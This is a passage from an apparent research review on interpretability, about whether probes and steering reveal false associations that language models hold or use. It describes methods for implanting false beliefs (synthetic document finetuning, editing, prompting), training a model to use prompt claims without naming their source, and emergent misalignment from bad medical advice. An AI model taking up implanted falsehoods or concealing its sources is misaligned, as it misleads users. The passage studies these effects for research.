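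Kazei's refusal probes are another example in which a probe's accuracy didn't predict how strongly its direction steered the model. A probe trained on activations from before the model's final rescaling step was as accurate as one trained on activations from after it, but pushing along the first probe's direction had half the effect.

### How an intervention can wake a dormant path

An intervention can also change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, explains that this happens when a patch combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but is normally inactive.

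Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but nothing later in the model reads it. Coordinate 2 drives the output but is always 0. A researcher patches from a true statement, A = (1, 0), into a false one, B = (−1, 0), along the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2). Patching along a direction replaces only the part of B that lies along v:

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B)v

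Here v·A = 1/√2 and v·B = −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying by v gives (1, 1), and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1 because the patch moved the variation in coordinate 1 into coordinate 2. The model never used coordinate 1, although the result makes it look as if the researcher has found where the model stores and uses the truth of the statement.

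The problem shows up with simpler patches, none of which changes the output. Copying either coordinate 1 alone or the whole activation gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying coordinate 2 alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both activations.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the task from Munigety's study, in which the model has to complete a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the answers the researcher wants. They searched a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream at the same layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the right name's lead over the other name, on average. At 100%, the two names are level, and a negative number means the lead grew.

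| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole activation did not have the intended effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, as we would expect if the model uses the direction.

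A feed-forward block can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, the block's last step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Many of them may still vary with the input, and a search can combine one of these with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give the wrong location for a landmark. That effect disappeared too when they removed the disconnected part.

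Adding a difference of means can activate a dormant path, even without a search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small network in which this happens. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on all the natural activations. Adding the difference of means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the natural activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. That output alone changes the network's decision. On another activation of the same class, the same addition changes the decision through a unit that the network normally uses. The two results look the same unless a researcher checks which unit was active.

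### Is this an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had helped to develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these results are ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third coordinate carries the input to the output. The output depends only on how far the activation lies along (0, 2, 1), and the third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies partly along that and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is disconnected from the output. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector has only 20% of the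 original effect. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, the full patch gives an output of 5 and the reduced one gives 1.8. A test that rejects a direction when removing its disconnected part greatly reduces the effect would therefore reject the third coordinate.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The patch in GPT-2's feed-forward block flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. In the landmark test, the search and the evaluation used the same single pair of facts. A direction found this way may only force one particular answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

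The objection about landmarks seems right, but the one about flipped answers is less convincing. Several components usually contribute to an answer, and a component that removes nearly half of the right name's lead has a substantial effect even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The argument from the small network is a good reason not to rely on removing the disconnected part, but it doesn't affect the test that copies the whole activation. That test correctly accepts the third coordinate in the small network, since copying everything from the run with input 5 gives an output of 5. It also correctly rejects the diagonal in the two-coordinate example. In GPT-2, it gave −8%.

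Even this test isn't decisive, because the block might contain two directions that the model uses but whose effects normally cancel. Copying the whole activation would then hide both effects. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to occur in enough blocks to explain their results.

A direction that can change the answer when patched may not help produce the answer in ordinary runs. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, this difference should matter to someone who thinks beliefs must be used. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the diagonal works perfectly, but coordinate 1 by itself neither changes the answer when patched nor helps produce it in ordinary runs.

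### How often do interventions use the wrong path?

We usually can't tell which path made an intervention succeed, because nobody knows all the paths in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by adding known paths to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The added units were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. Liu and Chen could switch these units off after an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

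One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the added paths involved unusual activity in individual units, distributed alignment search relied on them for 81–100% of its successes. An automatic search will therefore readily use a dormant path when an easy one is available, so its success rate doesn't show how the model normally does the task.

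On this task, checking whether the altered activation looked normal did not reliably identify successes that used an added path. Two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21–0.46, because these successes tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that an added path lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

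Liu and Chen instead check whether an intervention depends on unusual activity later in the model. They run the intervention again while keeping each later neuron within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally. If the decision then weakens a lot, it depended on unusual activity. In the four original models, which had no added paths, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on such activity. This suggests that standard interventions rarely succeed through a dormant path, at least on the tasks they tested.

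Two results qualify the low figure for standard interventions. When Liu and Chen ran searches that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to depend on unusual activity. The check also caught 80–94% of the successes that used added paths when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. If real dormant paths are mostly of this second kind, that figure would not include them.

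### What a sound test of use requires

Adding a direction shows that it can control the output at a given layer, but a test should also remove the direction to see whether the output depends on it there. In *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), adding a direction for English at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B reduced the share of Chinese characters in the model's replies to Chinese prompts from 89% to 0.3%. Removing the corresponding language direction in early or middle layers left the share at 89%. Only removal at the last layer reduced it sharply, to 17.6%.

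Removing a representation can also give misleading results, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or another component may compensate for the loss. Removal may also affect the model's answers to some questions but not others, as the patching experiments on Alice and Bob illustrate.

Both kinds of change need a comparison with random directions of the same size, since any large enough disturbance may alter a fragile answer. In Srivastav's test at layer 18, steering English prompts towards Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, while random pushes of equal size produced 2.7%. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions that the models had answered wrongly but could sometimes answer correctly. This corrected 3% of Gemma's answers, but a random direction with the same side effect corrected 9%, so the corrections are not evidence that steering recovered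 knowledge.

The size of the change matters too. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by as much as 15, which may take a model far outside its normal range. Kazei found that pushes in random directions had little effect when they were shorter than the activation itself, but a longer push in one of those directions disrupted refusals. The later activations should also look normal, since the results on added paths show that a normal size at the point of intervention isn't enough. When Liu and Chen penalised unusual later activity during the search in GPT-2, the share of successes that relied on an added path fell from nearly all to under 5%, though the penalty worked less well when the search could not use the genuine signal.

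Finally, the effect has to fit the content, which is why "baseball" is replaced with "tennis" and not just removed. Strengthening an association should also have the opposite effect to weakening it. Kazei's correctness direction did not meet this requirement, because pushing either way along it had much the same effect.

To claim that an association is inert, a researcher also needs evidence that the test could have detected an effect. For the basketball player, the researcher could replace "basketball" with "tennis" in the activation on her name, and separately replace "baseball" with "tennis", using the same method and a change of the same size. If only replacing "basketball" changes the answer about her sport, the method can detect information that the model uses at that token. The lack of effect from replacing "baseball" is then evidence that the model doesn't use the baseball association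 to answer that question.

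## Can an unused false association begin to drive answers?

A false association may stay out of a model's answers because the model declines to answer or because the correct attribute outweighs it. If that changes, the association could produce a hallucination, a false answer that the model presents as fact.

### How models hold back answers about unfamiliar names

Chat models often decline questions about people or things they don't recognise. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) investigates what inside the model produces these refusals. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last token of the name for one group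 but not the other.

Some of these features worked for all four types of entity. One was active on familiar names, and another on unfamiliar names, including altered versions of famous ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

Next, they asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it changed some answers. The model normally declined to give a birth date for "the player Wilson Brown", who doesn't exist. With the feature strengthened, it called him a professional baseball player and gave his birth date as 1 August 1994.

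Part of the explanation is that the later attention heads that copy attributes from a name to the final token attend more to names the model recognises. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention, even for known names, and that strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. If the activation on a name contains a false association with baseball, a mistaken signal of familiarity could therefore lead these heads to copy "baseball" into the answer. However, the steering vectors in the refusal experiments were about twice as long as the activation, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

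In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) found a direction in Llama 3 8B with a similar role. They compared the model's activations on questions about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, diseases, proteins and airports. A direction derived from the celebrity questions alone worked in the other categories. Steering one way along it made the model invent less and, at moderate strengths, barely affected its answers about real things. Steering the other way made it invent more, up to a point.

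Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to decline questions by default. Some of its features promote refusal and become active whenever a user asks the assistant something. If the model recognises the name in the question, features for known answers suppress the refusal features. The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so it declines to answer when a user asks which sport he plays. When researchers strengthened the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

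This mechanism can also fail in the same way on an ordinary question, without steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of its known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because it recognised his name. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

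Some models almost never refuse or hedge. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Before a model began its answer, simple measures of its activations separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00. Yet 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented, included only two refusals and one hedged reply. The difference in activations has almost no effect on whether these models answer, so a refusal would rarely prevent a stray association from shaping the answer.

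### Was the wrong attribute already there?

The answer about Wilson Brown has two possible explanations. The model may already have associated the name with baseball, perhaps because a company called Wilson makes baseball gloves, and the known-entity feature allowed that association to affect the answer. Or the model may have had no sport associated with the name and produced a likely one when it had to answer. Only the first explanation would mean that an existing but unused false association had begun to drive an answer.

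Some evidence suggests that models invent false answers. The name "Michael Batkin", for example, is unlikely to be associated with chess. Ardoin and colleagues also asked Llama 3 about the early signs of a made-up disease, "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder". It listed headaches, facial pain and numbness without steering, but gradual loss of movement and changes in bone shape when steered towards invention. The model apparently had no fixed description of the disease, although "neuro" and "osseous" suggested nerves and bones.

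Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest how a model could produce an attribute for a name it has never seen. For some relations, such as which country a landmark is in, one formula roughly converts the activation for any subject into the activation for the matching object:

predicted object = W·s + b

Here, s is the subject's activation, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject. The formula gives a result for invented landmarks as well as real ones.

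They used real facts to measure how well such a formula fits each of 15 relations. Then they asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 200 questions per relation about invented subjects. The better the formula fitted a relation, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States.

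Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that the formula causes the answers. The correlations could also arise because plausible answers are easier to guess for some relations than for others, since there are far fewer countries than possible names for a chief executive. The researchers' checks make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

The clearest evidence that a model can hold part of a false answer in advance comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people and trained small models on half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as their birth city. Otherwise, they chose the attribute at random. When ρ was high, the models confidently assigned attributes to unfamiliar people based on their surnames. Training models to say "I don't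 know" about unfamiliar people worked less well as ρ rose, and larger models, with up to 1 billion parameters, did no better.

In this experiment, the model had learned a general association between the surname and the city before anyone asked the question, but no training text had linked the city to that particular person. The model applied the association to someone new, so "already encoded" and "made up on the spot" are both partly right.

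The same design could deliberately produce inert false associations. At ρ = 0.9, about a tenth of the people in the training text have a randomly chosen city, which usually differs from the one their surname suggests. If the model gives the right city for one of these people, it may still associate the surname with the wrong one. A researcher could probe the name for the wrong city and, if the probe found it, test whether the association affected any answers. She would also know where the association came from, which is rarely possible with ordinary models.

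To find out whether steering releases existing associations, a researcher could start with several hundred unfamiliar names. She would use an attribute probe to read a sport from each one, then strengthen the known-entity feature and compare the model's answers with the readings. Some would match by chance. If 60% of the readings and 60% of the answers are "baseball", and the rest are "soccer", unrelated readings and answers would still agree on

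0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the names. Agreement on 90% would suggest that the associations were there before the steering. Replacing "baseball" with "tennis" in the activation, as before, would then show whether the steered answer depended on it. Repeating the question would not be enough, because a model might make the same guess every time.

### When a common association beats the right answer

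The model recognises the basketball player, so it doesn't refuse to answer. Her stray link to baseball doesn't change the answer because "basketball" outweighs "baseball". The risk is that some prompts will favour "baseball" enough to reverse this.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for errors in which one part of a question causes a model to neglect another. Their later paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. His strong association with "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

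To study this, they trained models on synthetic data in which a common pattern and a rare one shared most of their words but had different endings. None of the training data was wrong, but the models often completed the rare pattern with the common ending. This happened more often when the common pattern was more frequent, when the words that set the rare pattern apart made up less of the text, and when the model was larger. For frequency, they found that

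error rate = α log(P/P₀)

P is how many times more frequent the common pattern is, and α and P₀ are constants. The error rate is relative to how often the model completes the common pattern correctly. Under this formula, increasing P from 2 to 10 raises the error rate by as much as increasing it from 10 to 50. Formulas fitted to these models predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on other tasks with an average relative error of 8%.

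One of their examples shows how an ordinary change in wording can trigger an association. They asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, a thought experiment in which a living cat has an even chance of surviving. The model correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the words "dead cat". The puzzle's usual answer, which had no visible effect on the first reply, determined the second. This is a single case from an older model, but a user could easily have written either question.

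*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) follows this kind of competition through a model's layers by checking which words each activation is closest to. One prompt described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. By the last layer, words related to Elon Musk dominated, and the model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than the right name. Another prompt required a small Qwen model to interpret "bank" in a sentence about a river. Words about water still dominated at layer 15, but words about money had taken over by layers 23 and 27.

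They also measured how far the activation favoured words that fit the context. At the last layer, this score had a correlation of −0.863 with the rate of wrong answers. A strong correlation is expected there, because the model computes its answer directly from the last activation, so the score is close to a measurement of the answer itself. The shifts in earlier layers are more informative, but the main tests used models with at most about 1 billion parameters.

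Some evidence suggests that larger models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models factual questions and checked how often the things named in the question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often they appeared together, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when they were wrong. In the group where this happened most, most methods for detecting the smaller models' errors did little better than chance. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors driven by associations look like correct recall inside the model.

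### Dormant and permanently unused associations

We call an association dormant if it has not affected the answers to any prompts tested so far but would affect an answer on some ordinary input. We call it permanently unused if no ordinary input would make it affect an answer. Ordinary inputs are those the model is likely to receive in use, including the strange prompts attackers might write if they can reach the model.

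Only dormant associations are a practical risk. Users send text and usually can't alter a model's activations, so they won't see the effect of an association that only steering can activate. Anyone who can steer a model could make it produce falsehoods even without a stray association.

Steering alone therefore can't show that an association is dormant. The answer about Wilson Brown would point to a practical risk if some natural prompt activated the known-entity feature on that name strongly enough to produce the same answer. The Karpathy error is a real risk because an ordinary question caused it, whether or not the model had already linked him to that paper.

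A probe reading can't distinguish the two kinds of association either. Two models could compute the same activation, encoding "baseball", on the basketball player's name, while a later attention head copies "baseball" into some answers in one model and nothing ever uses it in the other. Any probe on that activation, however powerful, would give the same reading for both, because the difference lies in the later layers and in the prompts the models receive.

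A researcher can learn more by testing outputs. Suppose she tries n prompts drawn at random from real use, and removing the association changes none of the answers. If the association affected a share p of answers to such prompts, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 5% only when p is no larger than about 3/n. After 300 prompts, she can therefore be fairly confident that the association affects fewer than 1% of answers. But if the model receives 100,000 such prompts, the association could still affect up to 1,000 answers.

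Random testing is thus a poor way to find rare triggers. The studies of hallucination suggest more promising prompts to try. For the basketball player, a researcher could ask about her sport at the end of a long passage about baseball, or misspell her name so that it resembles a famous baseball player's. If these prompts also have no effect, it becomes more likely, though still not certain, that the association is permanently unused.

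### Does a dormant association already count as a belief?

Suppose a reliable truth probe classifies "She plays baseball" as true. If a readable truth signal is enough for belief, then the model believes the sentence whether the association is dormant or permanently unused. The difference matters to those who think belief depends on use or behaviour.

The best argument for counting a dormant association as a belief is that a trigger may only remove an obstacle to expressing it. Someone who thinks a colleague's figures are wrong may keep quiet in a meeting but say so when asked in private, and the private question didn't create the belief. Similarly, the known-entity feature carries no information about baseball, so if strengthening that feature makes a model answer "baseball" for a name the model already associated with baseball, the content of the answer came from the association.

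But a trigger can also change the tendency it is supposed to reveal. A rubber ball cooled in liquid nitrogen shatters when dropped, but this doesn't mean it was fragile at room temperature. Pushing the activation with a vector twice its length may likewise give the model a tendency it didn't have before. Even a gentle trigger may only make the model guess. A person who has to name a stranger's sport will guess one, but the guess doesn't show that they already believed it.

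An ordinary trigger can also produce a wrong answer without revealing a belief. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", even though they know it was Noah. The rest of the question fits the story so well that they overlook the wrong name. GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat looks like the same kind of slip, since the model got the short version of the question right.

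A dormant association is therefore more plausibly a belief if it affects the model's answers to many ordinary prompts and has the effects that a belief would have. On the fragmented account, it could then count as a belief for one kind of task, such as choosing presents. It is not a belief just because some prompt can make the model state it. If only one odd prompt brings it out, it is more reasonable to say that the model makes a mistake in that case.

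## Can probes tell a falsehood a model relies on from one it only repeats?

Truth probes are hard to check against a model's own false associations, because nobody knows in advance which ones the model has. Researchers can avoid this problem by implanting a false claim and comparing the probe's reading with what the model does. If the probe detects belief, it should rate the claim as true when the model reasons from it and defends it, but not when the model only repeats it.

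### Three ways to implant a claim

The most thorough comparison is in *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). They gave 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned recent events, half of them too recent to be in the model's training data.

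The simplest way to implant a claim is prompting, which means putting it in the system prompt. For each claim, the researchers had another model write the 20 most convincing prompts it could, and used the one that worked best.

Direct editing changes a few of the model's weights. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which targets a feed-forward block that helps the model recall the existing fact. It alters the block's weights so that the activation for the subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for the best temperature for baking a cake. The method is designed to leave other facts unchanged.

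Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on generated news articles, textbook chapters, academic papers and other documents that treat the claim as fact. The model learns to predict the text of these documents, just as it learned to predict text in its original training. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Testing how deep an implanted belief goes

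A model that states a claim when asked may only be repeating it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted claim resembles the model's ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model used the claim in indirect reasoning, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations on the claim resembled those on true statements.

To test indirect reasoning about the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models often used the false temperature after prompting or synthetic document finetuning, but usually not after direct editing. Direct edits often changed one aspect of a claim or one of its consequences without producing a coherent set of beliefs around it.

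Models responded differently to the challenges depending on whether the false claim came from prompting or synthetic document finetuning. In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters in 2022 had passed an amendment removing abortion protections, which they had actually rejected. The model finetuned on synthetic documents still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the directly edited model correctly said it had failed.

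Claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning also usually survived a four-turn argument with another AI model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In its reasoning, Qwen3-32B switched between the false claim and the truth at most about 10% of the time. The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The fragmented account of belief describes this kind of case.

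### What truth probes read from implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear truth probe on 200 true and false answers to questions about unrelated topics, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant. They applied it to questions that each had one true answer and one false answer that matched the implanted claim. They counted the claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

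Prompting and synthetic document finetuning often reversed the probe's classifications in this way, except on the most blatant falsehoods. The probe therefore didn't distinguish well between claims the model would keep making when questioned and claims it would immediately drop.

However, when the researchers added the warning that the model had learned something false, readings fell more for prompted claims than for claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning. The probe seems to have followed what the model would say in each context, much as it did in the conversations about chakras that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Comparing readings with and without a challenge could help show how firmly a model holds a claim, which a single reading may not show.

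Direct edits are the most relevant case, because a model can state an edited fact without using it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues name prompting and synthetic document finetuning as the methods that reversed the probe's classifications, and say direct editing performed poorly "across the board". This suggests that neither the probe nor the model's behaviour gave much sign that the model believed the edited claims.

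That agreement would be weak evidence that probes can recognise mere repetition. Many of the edits may have failed, leaving no repeated falsehood for the probe to classify. AlphaEdit is designed for short links, such as the one between France and its capital, and the researchers had to break each story into many separate sentences to use it. A better test would edit simple facts, keep only the cases in which the model reliably states the new answer but doesn't reason from it, and apply the probe to those.

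### A probe that looks for any trace of falsehood

The ordinary probe's training data contained no implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues also trained "adversarial" probes to label implanted falsehoods as false. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They included the true implanted claims so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

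These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, all of which were implanted by synthetic document finetuning. The misses on later events make sense, because a model with no training data about an event has no contrary information for a probe to find.

The ordinary probe can classify a subtle technical falsehood as true when an adversarial probe classifies it as false, even though both classify ordinary facts correctly. The two results come from models of different sizes, but they suggest that accuracy on ordinary facts is not enough to decide which probe is reading the model's beliefs.

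An adversarial probe's success also does not show that the model disbelieves the claim. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for things being normal. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have learned to associate implanted falsehoods with surprise, a confounder, rather than to detect disbelief.

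### Claims that a model makes in character

Role-play provides another comparison, because a model can state a character's false beliefs without sharing them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Charles Darwin would have believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

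They compared several ways of producing a character. Persona finetuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Character training began with a written account of the character's outlook. They trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this account over its usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written in character. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. This training can make a model endorse harmful views on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

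They set the scale of the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. A shift of +0.05 therefore means that training moved a group of false claims 5% of the way towards the average true statement. To test behaviour, they wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply. They then either objected that many experts disagreed or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

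| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Its probe shift is an average over statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while its behavioural results cover 13 kinds of statement, including ordinary factual errors. The researchers also used different layers, measuring this shift at layer 56 and the +0.12 for character training at layer 30. At layer 56, the figure for character training is +0.20.

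Character training changed the model's behaviour much more than the probe's readings. After character training, the model defended its character's false beliefs more than four times as often as it did after persona finetuning, and slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its false statements. But even at layer 56, the probe's readings for these beliefs had moved only a fifth of the way towards the average for true statements.

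A smaller experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues makes the mismatch clearer. They finetuned Llama on about 7,000 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician. The probe shift at layer 56 was +0.17, close to the figure for character training, but the model defended only 3% of the claims and used 26% in its reasoning. The two shifts are calculated slightly differently, but they are similar enough to suggest that the size of a shift poorly predicts what the model will do.

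The behaviour may not be the better evidence of belief, because the prompt that told the model whom to play was still present during the tests. A good actor playing Darwin would also defend the aether. Character training may have improved the model's acting more than it changed its beliefs. Testing the model's default belief, without that prompt, would help to distinguish better acting from changed beliefs.

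### Do the readings predict behaviour claim by claim?

A probe that distinguishes between kinds of training on average might still be no help in judging a particular claim. For the models with persona finetuning, Sturgeon and colleagues compared the probe's score for each of 1,800 claims with whether the model defended it. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the mean and about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model defended a claim.

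The scores in this comparison came from layer 30. In a separate check, the researchers found that their original probe worked well at layer 56 but could not tell true statements from false ones in a chat format at around layer 30. That failure may have weakened the correlation and is also a reason to be cautious about the +0.12 for character training.

Within each kind of statement, probe scores did not predict which claims the misaligned Llama model would defend. The model also often defended ordinary factual errors, although their probe scores had moved by only about 0.01. The high figures in the last row of the table therefore don't show that the model defended claims because it had come to represent them as true.

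Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The probes were trained on simple facts and may respond to something else when applied to plausible but outdated theories.

The choice of probe also greatly affects the measured shift. For character training at layer 56, a probe retrained on the new model gave a shift of +0.20, while the original model's probe gave +0.04. Keeping the original direction but resetting the scale for the new model gave +0.39. All three shifts are positive, which supports the claim that something changed, but the size of the change remains uncertain.

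Slocum and colleagues found that a prompt could make a probe classify a false claim as true, whereas in the role-play study, prompts that assigned a character barely changed the underlying readings. This apparent conflict probably arises because the first kind of prompt gave arguments for a particular claim, while the second specified who the model was and what that person knew. For example, a prompt can have a model play Darwin without suggesting that the aether exists.

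### Making a model believe its prompt

If models believe prompted claims only shallowly, further training might deepen the belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document, and then tested it on new claims.

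An answer counted as a success only if the model used the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The trained model was less convincing under pressure, and synthetic document finetuning on a single claim produced beliefs that were harder to dislodge.

They used a Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce later. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". At the end of the marked part of the prompt, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the difference between false and true claims had almost disappeared.

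The trained model also kept to false claims more often. On 80 false claims, it kept to the claim through two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But the probe's reading did not predict which claims the trained model would keep to. The correlation was 0.03, and the AUROC for picking out claims that the model never kept to was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

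A further stage of training rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning where they came from. Claims with more signs of falsity then survived less often (correlation −0.37, AUROC 0.79), the best agreement for individual claims in these studies. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making it believe the claims any more deeply.

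The low readings may also reflect where a claim appears rather than how the model judges it. When the researchers put well-known falsehoods in the marked part of the prompt, the trained models showed almost no sign of falsity. With the same falsehoods elsewhere in the system prompt, the average was 0.31–0.34 words. The models may have learned not to question anything in the marked part, which is different from believing it.

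### Why an implanted falsehood may differ from an ordinary one

Across these studies, internal readings agree with behaviour better for groups of claims than for individual ones. It is unclear how well the results apply to falsehoods a model learns in ordinary training, because implanting a claim itself leaves traces in the model.

Synthetic document finetuning makes a false claim more prominent than ordinary training would, because it repeats a consistent story thousands of times. Ordinary training might associate a basketball player with baseball through only a few confused articles. Slocum and colleagues found that the basic version of the method made models bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. In a small Qwen model, even the activations on unrelated web pages carried information about the subject. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced the problem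 but did not remove it. A probe may therefore find an implanted falsehood much more easily than a faint association.

Implanting a claim can also change how a model judges other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. After synthetic document finetuning on a single false claim, the average was 34%, although the model remained just as confident about things that do exist. The probe's reading for an implanted claim may therefore rise partly because the model has become more likely to accept unfamiliar claims in general.

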